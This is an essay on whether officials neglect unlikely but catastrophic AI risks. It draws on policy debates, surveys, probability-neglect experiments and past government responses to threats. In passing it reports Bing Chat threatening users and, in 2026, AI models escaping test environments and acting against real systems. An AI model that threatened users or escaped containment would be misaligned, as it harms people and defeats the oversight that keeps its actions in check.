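Officials can neglect a risk without thinking it is small, by asking for evidence that nobody could yet have. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several examples of people who want more evidence before governments act. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz,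 wanted regulators to wait until they understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of AI's dangers. Companies decide what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. A run of successes may also reveal little about the risk of a rare failure, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it exploded. Officials who act only on existing evidence will therefore tend to miss harms that are unprecedented, hard to measure or embarrassing to a company.

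Casper and colleagues take their historical cases from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one from Lofgren's letter, with the subjects removed, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's denial campaign and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

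The likeness is uncomfortable, but a principle can be sound even if people misuse it. Smoking in 1965 is also a poor match for catastrophic AI risk, because researchers had already linked cigarettes to lung cancer and the industry was casting doubt on that evidence. Critics of AI policy say that comparable evidence does not exist. Early research on the ozone layer and global warming is a better match. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and how the prediction led people to look for it.

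The people who raised the alarm were right in all these cases. A fair sample would include some who were wrong or exaggerated, and the campaigners at Love Canal might be among them.

Casper and colleagues also criticise a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy because it did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. Readers deserved to know this, but the ties do not weaken the argument for waiting.

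Their own proposal avoids much of the dispute. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. A government that knows little about a risk may have good reason to postpone a ban, but it still has a reason to require companies to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the dangers. These rules produce the missing evidence, and the burden on companies is mainly paperwork.

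Someone who shares Mauroni's doubts could support reporting rules, since Mauroni complains that nobody has supplied the probabilities. Companies may object that such rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That is a good answer if officials weigh what they learn, but an incident report can also be a gripping story and may persuade people for that reason.

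### Why some of them want to use fear

Sunstein suggests that the mental habits that make people complacent can also be used to overcome their complacency. Reminding people of times things went wrong makes a disaster easier to imagine, and probability neglect then makes them keen to avoid it. He adds that overreaction can be as serious a problem as complacency.

There is no past AI catastrophe to recall, so campaigners and journalists have to invent one or find a comparison. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios has readers imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a 1-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison makes a forecast feel like a safety warning and obscures the fact that, unlike Boeing, which can count crashes, people who forecast an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count.

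Sandman doubts that numbers change many people's minds. He was responding to the Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, which had reported that the average person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The comparison depended on a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which was an assumption in a study of the economics of climate change, not an estimate. The group published a correction. Sandman thinks that even a sound figure would have persuaded few people, and that campaigners have to make a risk more upsetting, as Mothers Against Drunk Driving did.

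But he also explains how this can fail. People who are already terrified may retreat further into denial. People torn between "terrible" and "unlikely" tend to raise whichever point the speaker leaves out, so dwelling on the horror may prompt them to think about the long odds. For such listeners, he recommends stressing how unlikely the disaster is and letting them object that it would be terrible. On this view, Casagrande's test tubes were better suited to officials who had never thought about the subject than to those who were undecided.

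A more basic problem with fear as a remedy is that, if it works by making people stop thinking about probability, it will work just as well for a danger with a 1 in 100 million chance as for one with a 1 in 100 chance. Fear can get officials to pay attention, but they still need an estimate of the probability to decide how much to do. Price's slogan and the reporting rules that Casper and his co-authors favour avoid this problem because neither depends on people ignoring the odds.

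### How worried officials and voters are

Direct evidence about officials is scarce. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom were working or had worked for the federal government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit.

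These people do not treat the risk as zero, but they may not be typical. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, found them through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI important.

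The answers also need careful reading because AI could operate outside human control without causing a catastrophe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control, but 33% is far from certainty.

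The best support for the claim that officials neglect catastrophic AI risk is what respondents wrote about their colleagues. Nearly all who addressed the point thought that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI and is slow to adapt. One wrote, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." But another complained that leaders had focused too much on risk and were holding back innovation. Underestimating how fast AI is advancing is also different from underestimating its dangers, although the first may well lead to the second.

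Members of Congress mostly say little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes a search for every member's public statements on AI, using one language model to find them and another to score them. About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and for 151 the search found no substantial quotation about AI at all. Many of the others talked mainly about competition with China. The author warns that the scores are noisy, and a member who has said nothing in public may still have a view.

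Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that the government could not ignore the danger of extinction even if the odds were 1 in 1,000, because "one in a 1000 happens". He reaches much the same conclusion as Price, and he mentions a probability. But his reason would apply equally to odds of one in a million, since events that unlikely also happen. Beyer would pass the insensitivity test only if he were much less worried at those odds, and his remark doesn't show whether he would be.

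Some officials become concerned when someone raises the subject with them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House subcommittee's meeting with AI executives and academics that turned to fears of destruction. ControlAI (2026), a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, claims that most decision-makers are "still in the dark" about the risk of extinction, and says it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three of its staff worked on outreach to the British parliament, starting with no contacts there, and two debates in the House of Lords followed.

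A small team of strangers would probably have had less success if lawmakers had already considered the risk and judged it tiny. The lawmakers' response suggests that many had not thought about it, but it doesn't show whether the briefings corrected a mistake or started a cascade.

According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI would likely make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

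Voters do support action when a pollster proposes it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters prefer required to voluntary government review of the most capable models by 65% to 22%. Concern about AI ranged from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters backed a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until safeguards exist. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and voters give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. Still, the results suggest that the public would like more caution but gives the subject little thought.

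### When low concern is reasonable

Critics can reply that people worry little about catastrophic AI risk because it is unlikely. Low concern can be reasonable even when the odds are higher. A voter who can influence rent but not the risk of extinction may sensibly put housing first, and someone who expects extinction in 300 years may not count it among this year's issues. The Argument's question, as reported, did not include a time frame.

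This reply applies to people who have considered the odds, and some opponents of the California bill could say they had. It is less convincing for the voters who called extinction likely. Even if many of them answered carelessly, their priorities hardly reflect the probability they gave. The reply also doesn't apply to the practitioners who think the risk exceeds what they would accept. In their foreword to the survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, say these experts have reached a judgement that their institutions have not yet acted on.

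The critics also make two incompatible arguments. Mauroni calls AI-assisted bioterrorism a remote risk, which implies at least a rough estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AGI "is not meaningful" because there are no past data. If they are right, nobody can justify low concern by saying that the odds are low, and officials would need a rule for choosing without probabilities.

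Those who argue that officials neglect catastrophic AI risk have a similar difficulty, because officials' calm alone does not prove neglect. They need either a good estimate of the risk or evidence that officials stay calm whatever estimate they see.

Events in 2026 offered a rough test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers on July 15, shortly before companies and researchers began to disclose cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments and acted against real systems. Anyone who had thought such escapes nearly impossible should have become more worried. In September, Axios described alarm in Washington as "slowly intensifying" and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Officials might have reacted this way because they were revising their estimates or because they had read frightening news.

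## Experiments on fear and attention to probability

Psychologists can separate those two explanations in the laboratory by changing the stated odds while keeping the frightening details the same. In most of these experiments, they ask people how much they would pay to avoid some harm. People whose answers hardly change with the odds count as insensitive to probability.

### Electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that might end badly. For some, the bad outcome was a $20 penalty. For others, it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", which is affect-rich, meaning that it arouses strong feeling. Each person considered only one probability of the bad outcome (1%, 99% or 100%).

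The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. A near-certain shock therefore seemed less bad than a near-certain penalty, but people would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents.

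A poor grasp of percentages cannot explain the flat payments for the shock, because the people who faced the penalty read the same percentages and their payments rose eighteenfold. They were not perfectly rational either, since they offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty, five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

On a more charitable reading of the $7, people may have been paying to avoid the wait as well as the shock. Sunstein describes studies in which people sat through a countdown to a possible shock. They became more aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting one made no difference. If the dread is equally unpleasant at any odds, it might be sensible to pay the same amount to avoid it. Sunstein accepts a version of this argument for governments, saying that public fear is a real harm and that a safeguard can be worthwhile if it reduces fear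 enough, even when the danger is remote. But an official who spends money for that reason should not expect it to prevent many pandemics.

Probability can also affect people's spending more than their worry. In another study that Sunstein cites, people named the most they would pay for risky investments. These amounts changed with the probability of loss, but people's reported worry hardly did. An official might likewise feel just as anxious about an AI-assisted pandemic at odds of one in 100 as at one in 10,000 and still budget sensibly for it, so spending is better evidence of probability neglect than an anxious speech.

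### Arsenic and the law students

Sunstein ran his own experiment to test whether a vivid description would make people less sensitive to the odds. He recruited 83 law students at the University of Chicago and based his question on a choice the Environmental Protection Agency faced over arsenic in drinking water. Each student gave the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, choosing from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". Half the students read only that the disease was cancer, and the rest read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful", with a short description of what it does to the body. Their mean answers, with medians in brackets, were as follows.

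| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Vivid description | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) | $103.57 ($50) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $220.73 ($100) |
| Both risks | $129.61 ($50) | $188.33 ($100) | $161.45 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to the students who read the vivid description. The average payments fit this prediction, since the higher risk raised them by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. But the difference between those increases, which the experiment was designed to test, was not statistically significant. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

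The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. In dollars, the higher risk added $123 to the average payment with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one. Most of the gap between 173% and 81% arises because students who read the vivid description would already pay more at the lower risk. Sunstein calls the result "highly suggestive", which seems too strong.

His other main finding is firmer. Across all the students, a risk ten times as large only about doubled the average payment, a statistically significant increase. Even with the plain description, the students responded far too weakly to probability. Their average payments in that case work out to about $71 million for each cancer prevented at the lower risk and $19 million at the higher one. The gruesome description by itself raised the average payment by about half as much as the tenfold increase in risk did, but that effect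 was not statistically significant either.

Later accounts make the arsenic result sound stronger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write in the abstract of the 2011 version of their paper on fearsome risks that willingness to pay to remove the vividly described risk "did not vary" although the risk varied tenfold. In the 2002 table, the median stayed at $100, but the mean did vary. The median could also miss small changes in willingness to pay, because the students could not choose an amount between $50 and $100, or between $100 and $200.

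The two papers may not use the same data. *Fear Factor* (2011), a short article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading the emotional description, which matches the 2002 medians of $25 and $100. But another Reason article, *Fear Itself*, reports that law students who had read the gruesome description would pay $210 to avoid such a risk, and no group in the 2002 table gave that figure. Zeckhauser and Sunstein most likely added or substituted new students. The arsenic study's 2002 data do not show that vivid fear abolishes sensitivity to probability, so the 2011 result is the better one to cite for that claim.

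The 2011 abstract also reports a second experiment on shocks, in which people said how much they would have to be paid to accept one. They asked for the same amount whether the chance of a shock was 1% or 100%.

### The replication that failed

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published experiments and failed to replicate one of the 2001 findings. They gave each experiment to about half of 125 groups of participants. The 125 groups contained 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

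They took the first experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, which offered a choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50 and did not involve electric shocks. In the original, which had 40 participants, 35% preferred the kiss when they were certain to get whatever they chose, but 70% preferred it when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that feelings influence people's choices more when the outcome is unlikely.

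Klein and colleagues gave 7,218 people the same choice, and 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain, compared with 47% when it was unlikely (odds ratio 0.87). The difference was tiny but statistically significant because the sample was so large. Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted that the kiss would be more popular when it was unlikely.

This is only indirect evidence against the shock result, because *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock experiment, and a film star's kiss arouses hope rather than dread. But Rottenstreich and Hsee explained both results with one theory, and that theory now has less evidence behind it. Across the whole project, only 15 of the 28 experiments again produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the typical effect was about a quarter of its original size. Klein and colleagues did not choose the 28 at random, so this is not a success rate for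 psychology in general, but it is a reason to be careful with any small experiment from that period.

FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists this attempt as the only one on the 2001 paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and marks it as failed. Readers could easily take this to mean that the electric-shock result failed to replicate, but that project has not tested it.

### Distorting the odds or ignoring them

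Sunstein interprets the shock result as probability neglect, but Rottenstreich and Hsee explain it with prospect theory, arguing that people distort probabilities more when an outcome arouses strong feeling.

Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues have tried to tell the two apart. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz first asked students in Basel, for each of 12 side effects ranging from fatigue to memory loss, how much extra they would pay for a drug that did not cause it. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause side effects, and between pairs of gambles that might lose money. The possible losses were the student's own prices for the side effects, so a student who judged drugs and gambles in the same way should have made the same choice in both. In the first experiment, students reversed their choice 46% of the time.

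Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing a fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 francs for B, so a student who considers the probabilities takes B. A student who ignores them compares only the side effects and takes A, because a fever is less bad. This second student follows the maximin rule, which psychologists call minimax when they apply it to losses. With enough such choices, researchers can tell which rule better fits each student.

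But drug A would also attract a student who distorts the odds heavily. Prospect theory describes the distortion with a weighting function, which converts a probability *p* into the weight that a person gives it:

*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / [δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, measures how sensitive someone is to differences in probability, and δ measures how much weight they give to bad outcomes overall. If γ is 0, the person gives every probability the same weight, δ / (δ + 1), and so ignores the odds. Neglect is therefore the extreme case of distortion, and comparing two drugs with middling probabilities cannot distinguish it from milder distortion.

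Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) addressed this problem in a further experiment in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*. They gave each of 82 students 44 pairs of drugs and 44 matching pairs of gambles. In nearly all the drug pairs, one drug had the milder but more probable side effect, and the odds were set so that prospect theory and maximin usually predicted different choices. Some odds were as extreme as 0.3% or 98%, because someone who merely distorts probabilities should still respond strongly to those near 0% or 100%. Prospect theory has four adjustable numbers and can fit almost anyone's choices, while maximin has only one, so Suter and colleagues penalised prospect theory for its flexibility when comparing them.

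Among the students who saw the side effects without prices, the average γ was 0.49 for the gambles and 0.34 for the drugs, and the average δ was 1.72 for the gambles and 5.58 for the drugs. With these averages, the formula gives a 1% chance of losing money a weight of about 15%, and a 1% chance of a side effect a weight of about 54%. A 99% chance gets a weight of about 95% in both cases. Students differed a great deal, so few will have had exactly these weights, but the averages show how distortion can look much like neglect.

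The table gives the percentage of students whose choices best fitted each type of rule, first for money and then for side effects.

| Experiment | Weighs the odds | Ignores the odds | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 students | 60% → 30% | 5% → 45% | 35% → 25% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 students | 73% → 20% | 21% → 76% | 6% → 4% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 students, side effects only | 95% → 29% | 0% → 31% | 5% → 40% |
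| Suter and colleagues, 40 students, side effects with prices | 92.5% → 32.5% | 2.5% → 22.5% | 5% → 45% |

Pachur and colleagues classified each student by comparing maximin with a simple calculation of expected loss. That calculation leaves no room for distorted odds, so a student who distorted them heavily might have seemed to ignore them. Pachur and colleagues also fit prospect theory to all the students' choices pooled together, and for side effects it did about as well as maximin. Suter and colleagues compared maximin with prospect theory student by student and found that a much smaller share ignored the odds. In both experiments, many students stopped weighing the odds in the usual way when side effects replaced money. But Suter's results suggest that only between a fifth and a third of them ignored the odds outright. About as many distorted them, and the largest group did something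 that neither theory describes well.

In their third experiment, Pachur and colleagues also recorded what the students looked at by having them click on boxes to see each outcome and each probability. When the choice involved money, the students opened each kind of box about 5.5 times per problem. When it involved side effects, they opened the outcomes 4.5 times and the probabilities 4.0 times. They still looked at the probabilities of side effects, but mainly differed in how they used the information.

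The psychologists McGraw, Shafir and Todorov had suggested in 2010 that such results have nothing to do with emotion, and arise because people can easily multiply a sum of money by a percentage but don't know how to do the same with insomnia. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half the students the prices they had put on the side effects, which made little difference to their choices. Students were also less sensitive to probability for more upsetting side effects than for less upsetting ones, and for larger, more upsetting sums of money than for smaller ones.

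The result for money is relevant to both sides of the AI debate. If a large financial loss can make people pay less attention to the odds, a frightening forecast of what regulation might cost the economy, or of falling behind China, could also distort an official's judgement.

Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, found the same pattern among 153 students in Belgium. More than 80% weighed the odds when the choice was about money, but about 61% ignored them when it was about side effects. (The method for classifying students left out prospect theory.) The researchers told half the students to choose as fast as they could. If strong feelings use up mental capacity, hurrying should have led more students to ignore the odds, but the same share did so with and without time pressure. The researchers suspect that people simplify the choice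 to avoid regret, though they call this speculative.

In all these experiments, the option with the lower expected loss counts as the better one, but a student who accepts a higher chance of fever to rule out memory loss may simply be cautious. The contrast with the same student's choices about money suggests something other than caution, but only if the student priced the side effects accurately. Side effects that last a week are also very mild compared with an engineered pandemic. If greater dread means less attention to probability, officials thinking about a pandemic might neglect it more than the students did, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

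### Nothing, or far too much

Experiments on insurance provide evidence that people overreact to small risks, which critics of AI policy need for their argument, but also that people treat small risks as zero, which the critics' opponents need for theirs.

Sunstein reports that McClelland and colleagues (1993) found that people's offers for insurance against unlikely losses fall into two groups. Some people treat the risk as zero and offer little or nothing, while others offer far more than the expected loss. Sunstein takes this as evidence that people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe".

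Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (2001) found that people offered about the same amount for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Average offers were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In both cases the largest risk was about 100 times the smallest, so payments should have differed about a hundredfold.

People in Kunreuther's study neglected probability without reading any gruesome description, which complicates the claim that vivid worst cases cause the neglect. Each person saw only one probability, and it is hard to say whether 1 in 1,000,000 is large or small without something to compare it with. Seeing several risks together helps, but people still respond too little to the differences. In a British study from 1985, more than 40% of people who considered different risks of death side by side offered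 the same amount for very different reductions in risk. A study ten years later found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, when they should have paid about three times as much.

Seat belts are the clearest case of people rounding a small risk down to zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90% said they would not wear a belt. That choice is defensible for one trip, but someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, and their total chance of dying in an accident is about 1%.

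Presentation may affect reactions to estimates of catastrophic risk in the same way. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker as 0.15% before AI's help and 1.0% after it. If these chances stayed constant for 30 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be about 4% without AI's help and about 26% with it. An official who hears only the yearly figures could consider both unlikely, while one who hears the 30-year figures might be alarmed, even though each set of figures can be calculated from the other.

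Sunstein also notes that people find cutting a risk from 1% to zero far more appealing than cutting it from 4% to 3%, though both save the same number of people. This preference for eliminating a risk may have inflated the payments in his arsenic study, where participants were offered complete elimination. It would also give a proposal to ban a technology an advantage over one to make it safer, whatever their costs and benefits.

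### Nuclear waste, radon and the risk ladder

In the 1990s Peter Sandman and his colleagues tested his idea that outrage, more than the size of a risk, determines how people react. They compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which angers people, with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground and that most people tolerate. According to Sunstein, people who read about the nuclear waste reacted no differently when its risk was ten times as high, at 1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Even when the two hazards carried the same risk, people found the nuclear waste much more threatening and were much more inclined to act. Sandman and his colleagues estimated that outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

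That figure could mean that outrage has a very large effect, or that people hardly respond to a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Given Kunreuther's results, the second reading is at least as plausible. Some of the outrage may also be reasonable. People may care about whether someone chose to create a risk as well as about the number of deaths, and a company or government chose to create the nuclear waste, whereas nobody chose the radon.

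Sandman's team then tried to correct the effect with information. The most useful tool was a risk ladder, a chart that arranges risks by size so that readers can see where a new one belongs. The team combined it with comparisons to everyday risks and an action standard, the level at which an authority advises people to act. These aids weakened the influence of outrage, but outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference in risk. The aids worked best when they came from a source that people trusted and considered neutral. Giving the probability alone had little effect, even when people trusted the source.

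Sunstein cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing a very small risk, even though most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance. A single frightening word can also increase concern. In one experiment, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism.

Price's comparison between AI and the accident rate in commercial aviation is a ladder with one rung. A fuller ladder for AI would need probabilities for the other rungs, and some of the people who would have to agree on them think no such probabilities exist.

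### From students to officials

Officials have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. Sunstein expects experts to be more alert to probability than the public, because they usually think about how many lives are at stake. He also reports that people neglect probability less when they can see what they would give up. Frequent flyers, for example, are less willing than other travellers to pay or queue for protection against a small risk of disaster, presumably because they would have to do so often. A budget office that must take a programme's money from elsewhere is in a similar position. Competition can also correct individual errors. Workers in dangerous jobs earn higher wages, which suggests that labour markets respond to differences in risk that people miss in surveys.

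The evidence on education is mixed. Sunstein's law students were much more sensitive to probability than the people in Kunreuther's study, but the questions also differed, and a tenfold increase in risk only doubled what the students would pay.

Other findings suggest that officials may do no better. In a 1997 study by Huber and colleagues, people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for the probabilities. Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier found in 2019 that the gap between medical and monetary choices persists when people choose for someone else, as officials do, even though one might expect that distance to cool their emotions. Frank and Pachur report that the gap is similar in younger and older adults, which matters because officials are older than most volunteers. If Philips and colleagues are right, giving officials more time to decide would not help much either.

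How officials receive information may matter more than who they are. A briefing on engineered pandemics usually covers only that threat, and when people in Kunreuther's study saw one risk alone, their payments stayed flat across probabilities. Casagrande's test tubes likewise arrived at the White House complex with no second box, for chemical weapons or influenza, to compare them with. An official who saw several threats together, with an estimate for each, would be better able to notice a hundredfold difference, though the British studies suggest that many people would still respond to it too weakly.

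None of these experiments asked about AI. The researchers told participants the odds, and participants had little reason to doubt them, but officials who ask about catastrophic AI risk hear conflicting estimates. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting risk estimates, one from industry and one from the government, and found that they gave more weight to the higher one, whichever source it came from. If officials do the same, a forecaster who says 10% will influence them more than one who says 0.1%, even if the second has the better record. But people who have already put a danger in the "safe" category may not ask for an estimate at all.

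## How governments have handled frightening, unlikely threats before

Records of government decisions are messier evidence than experiments, but they often show what officials knew beforehand about a threat's probability, and sometimes whether it influenced them.

### Apples and Alar

When the public was most alarmed about Love Canal, nobody had a settled estimate of the danger. Regulators did have one for Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping early. In early 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the average consumer's lifetime risk of cancer from Alar at about 45 in a million, a deliberately cautious figure. The agency announced it would ban Alar, a process it expected to take about 18 months.

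A few weeks later the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised an estimate by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, that the risk to young children was about 240 in a million. Parents threw out apple juice, and schools in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago took apples off the menu. Growers put their losses at more than $100 million. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops within months.

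By the EPA's estimate, eating treated apples for another 18 months would have raised the average person's chance of cancer by about one in a million. Children faced a higher risk because they eat more apples for their size, but dropping apples overnight is still hard to justify. The ban is easier to defend, because a lifetime risk of 45 in a million across 250 million Americans comes to about 160 cancers a year, and the chemical's main benefit was firmer, redder fruit.

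The EPA, which had the estimate, reacted more calmly than the schools. But a school board loses little by giving up apples for a few weeks and avoids an argument with parents, so it may have been more concerned about being blamed than about the cancer risk.

### Anthrax letters and smallpox vaccine

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, five of whom died. Nobody knew who had sent the letters or whether more were coming, so a strong response was reasonable.

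Officials also underreacted during those weeks. They promptly gave antibiotics to Senate staff. But they wrongly believed that spores could not escape from a sealed envelope, so at first they did not treat the less visible workers at the Washington mail centre that had sorted the letters, two of whom died.

Congress kept spending on biodefence after the emergency of the 2001 anthrax attacks had passed. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. The government gave a small company called VaxGen an early contract, worth $877 million, for a new anthrax vaccine, then cancelled it two years later when the company fell behind. Congress could not have known in 2004 that the FBI would blame the attacks on Bruce Ivins, one of the Army's own biodefence scientists, but paying for more research on dangerous germs also gave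 more people the kind of access he had.

The smallpox vaccination campaign is easier to judge because officials could estimate the vaccine's risk. Smallpox had not circulated since the 1970s, but the Soviet Union had turned it into a weapon, and American officials suspected that Iraq might have the virus. Data from the 1960s suggested that the vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating up to about 20,000 health workers. In December President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 troops, a similar number of health workers, and later up to 10 million emergency workers. He also said that the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

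Vaccinating 500,000 health workers would have caused about one death at most. Suppose it would also have saved 1,000 lives in an outbreak, because hospitals could have treated patients without staff catching the disease. On average, the campaign would then have prevented more deaths than it caused if the chance of an attack was above 1 in 1,000. Vaccinating 10 million people would have caused 10 to 20 deaths, so even if it saved another 1,000 lives in an outbreak, the chance of an attack would have had to be above 1 or 2 in 100. The small campaign made sense even if an attack was fairly unlikely, but the large one needed a much better reason to expect an attack.

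The government never published an estimate of that chance, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine later criticised it for failing to explain the reasons for the campaign. Most health workers declined the vaccine, and fewer than 40,000 civilians received it. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, vaccinated about 450,000 people in six months. About one in 10,000 of those vaccinated for the first time developed heart inflammation, which planners had not expected. A few civilians died of heart attacks soon after vaccination, although investigators could not show that the vaccine caused the deaths.

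Probability neglect could explain why the number of health workers in the plan grew 25-fold in six months with no publicly known change in the odds of an attack, but two other explanations don't require anyone to have ignored the odds. The government was preparing to invade Iraq, and its officials had good reason to think that a war would make an attack more likely. Critics suspected that the campaign was also meant to build support for the war. Iraq was later found to have no smallpox, but the original decision can't be judged foolish on that basis, because the discovery came afterward.

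### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005, killed at least 1,400 people along its path and did about $125 billion of damage. Thirteen months earlier, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, officials had planned for a very similar disaster, in which a storm flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. Funding problems delayed the follow-up meetings, and the planners had not worked out how to evacuate the roughly 100,000 residents who had no car.

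They had a vivid worst case and an estimate of its probability, and the worst case did not make them overreact. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, thought they would hold against any storm expected more often than once in 200 or 300 years. Its commander said afterwards that the city had been unlucky, because the chance of such a storm was half of one per cent.

A yearly risk of half of one per cent adds up to a 22% chance of disaster over 50 years. With $125 billion at stake, the expected loss is more than $600 million a year. For 2006 the White House had requested $3 million for the main levee project around the city, although the Corps could have used about $20 million. Given these figures, the White House seems to have treated a small risk as if it were zero.

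However, the extra money would probably not have saved the city. Engineers who investigated found that several floodwalls had collapsed under less water than they were designed to hold. Because the design was faulty, the true risk had been higher than 1 in 200, and officials who relied on the Corps' figure could not have known this. The government then spent about $14 billion on a new system designed for a storm with a 1% chance of striking in any year, nominally a lower standard than the old one.

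Sunstein's account in The New Republic of optimism and false alarms fits the residents who ignored the warnings. It fits the officials less well, since they paid for the exercise and did not deny the danger. Healy and Malhotra, two political scientists, reported in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. So even an official who understood the odds would have had little to gain from a better levee.

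### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

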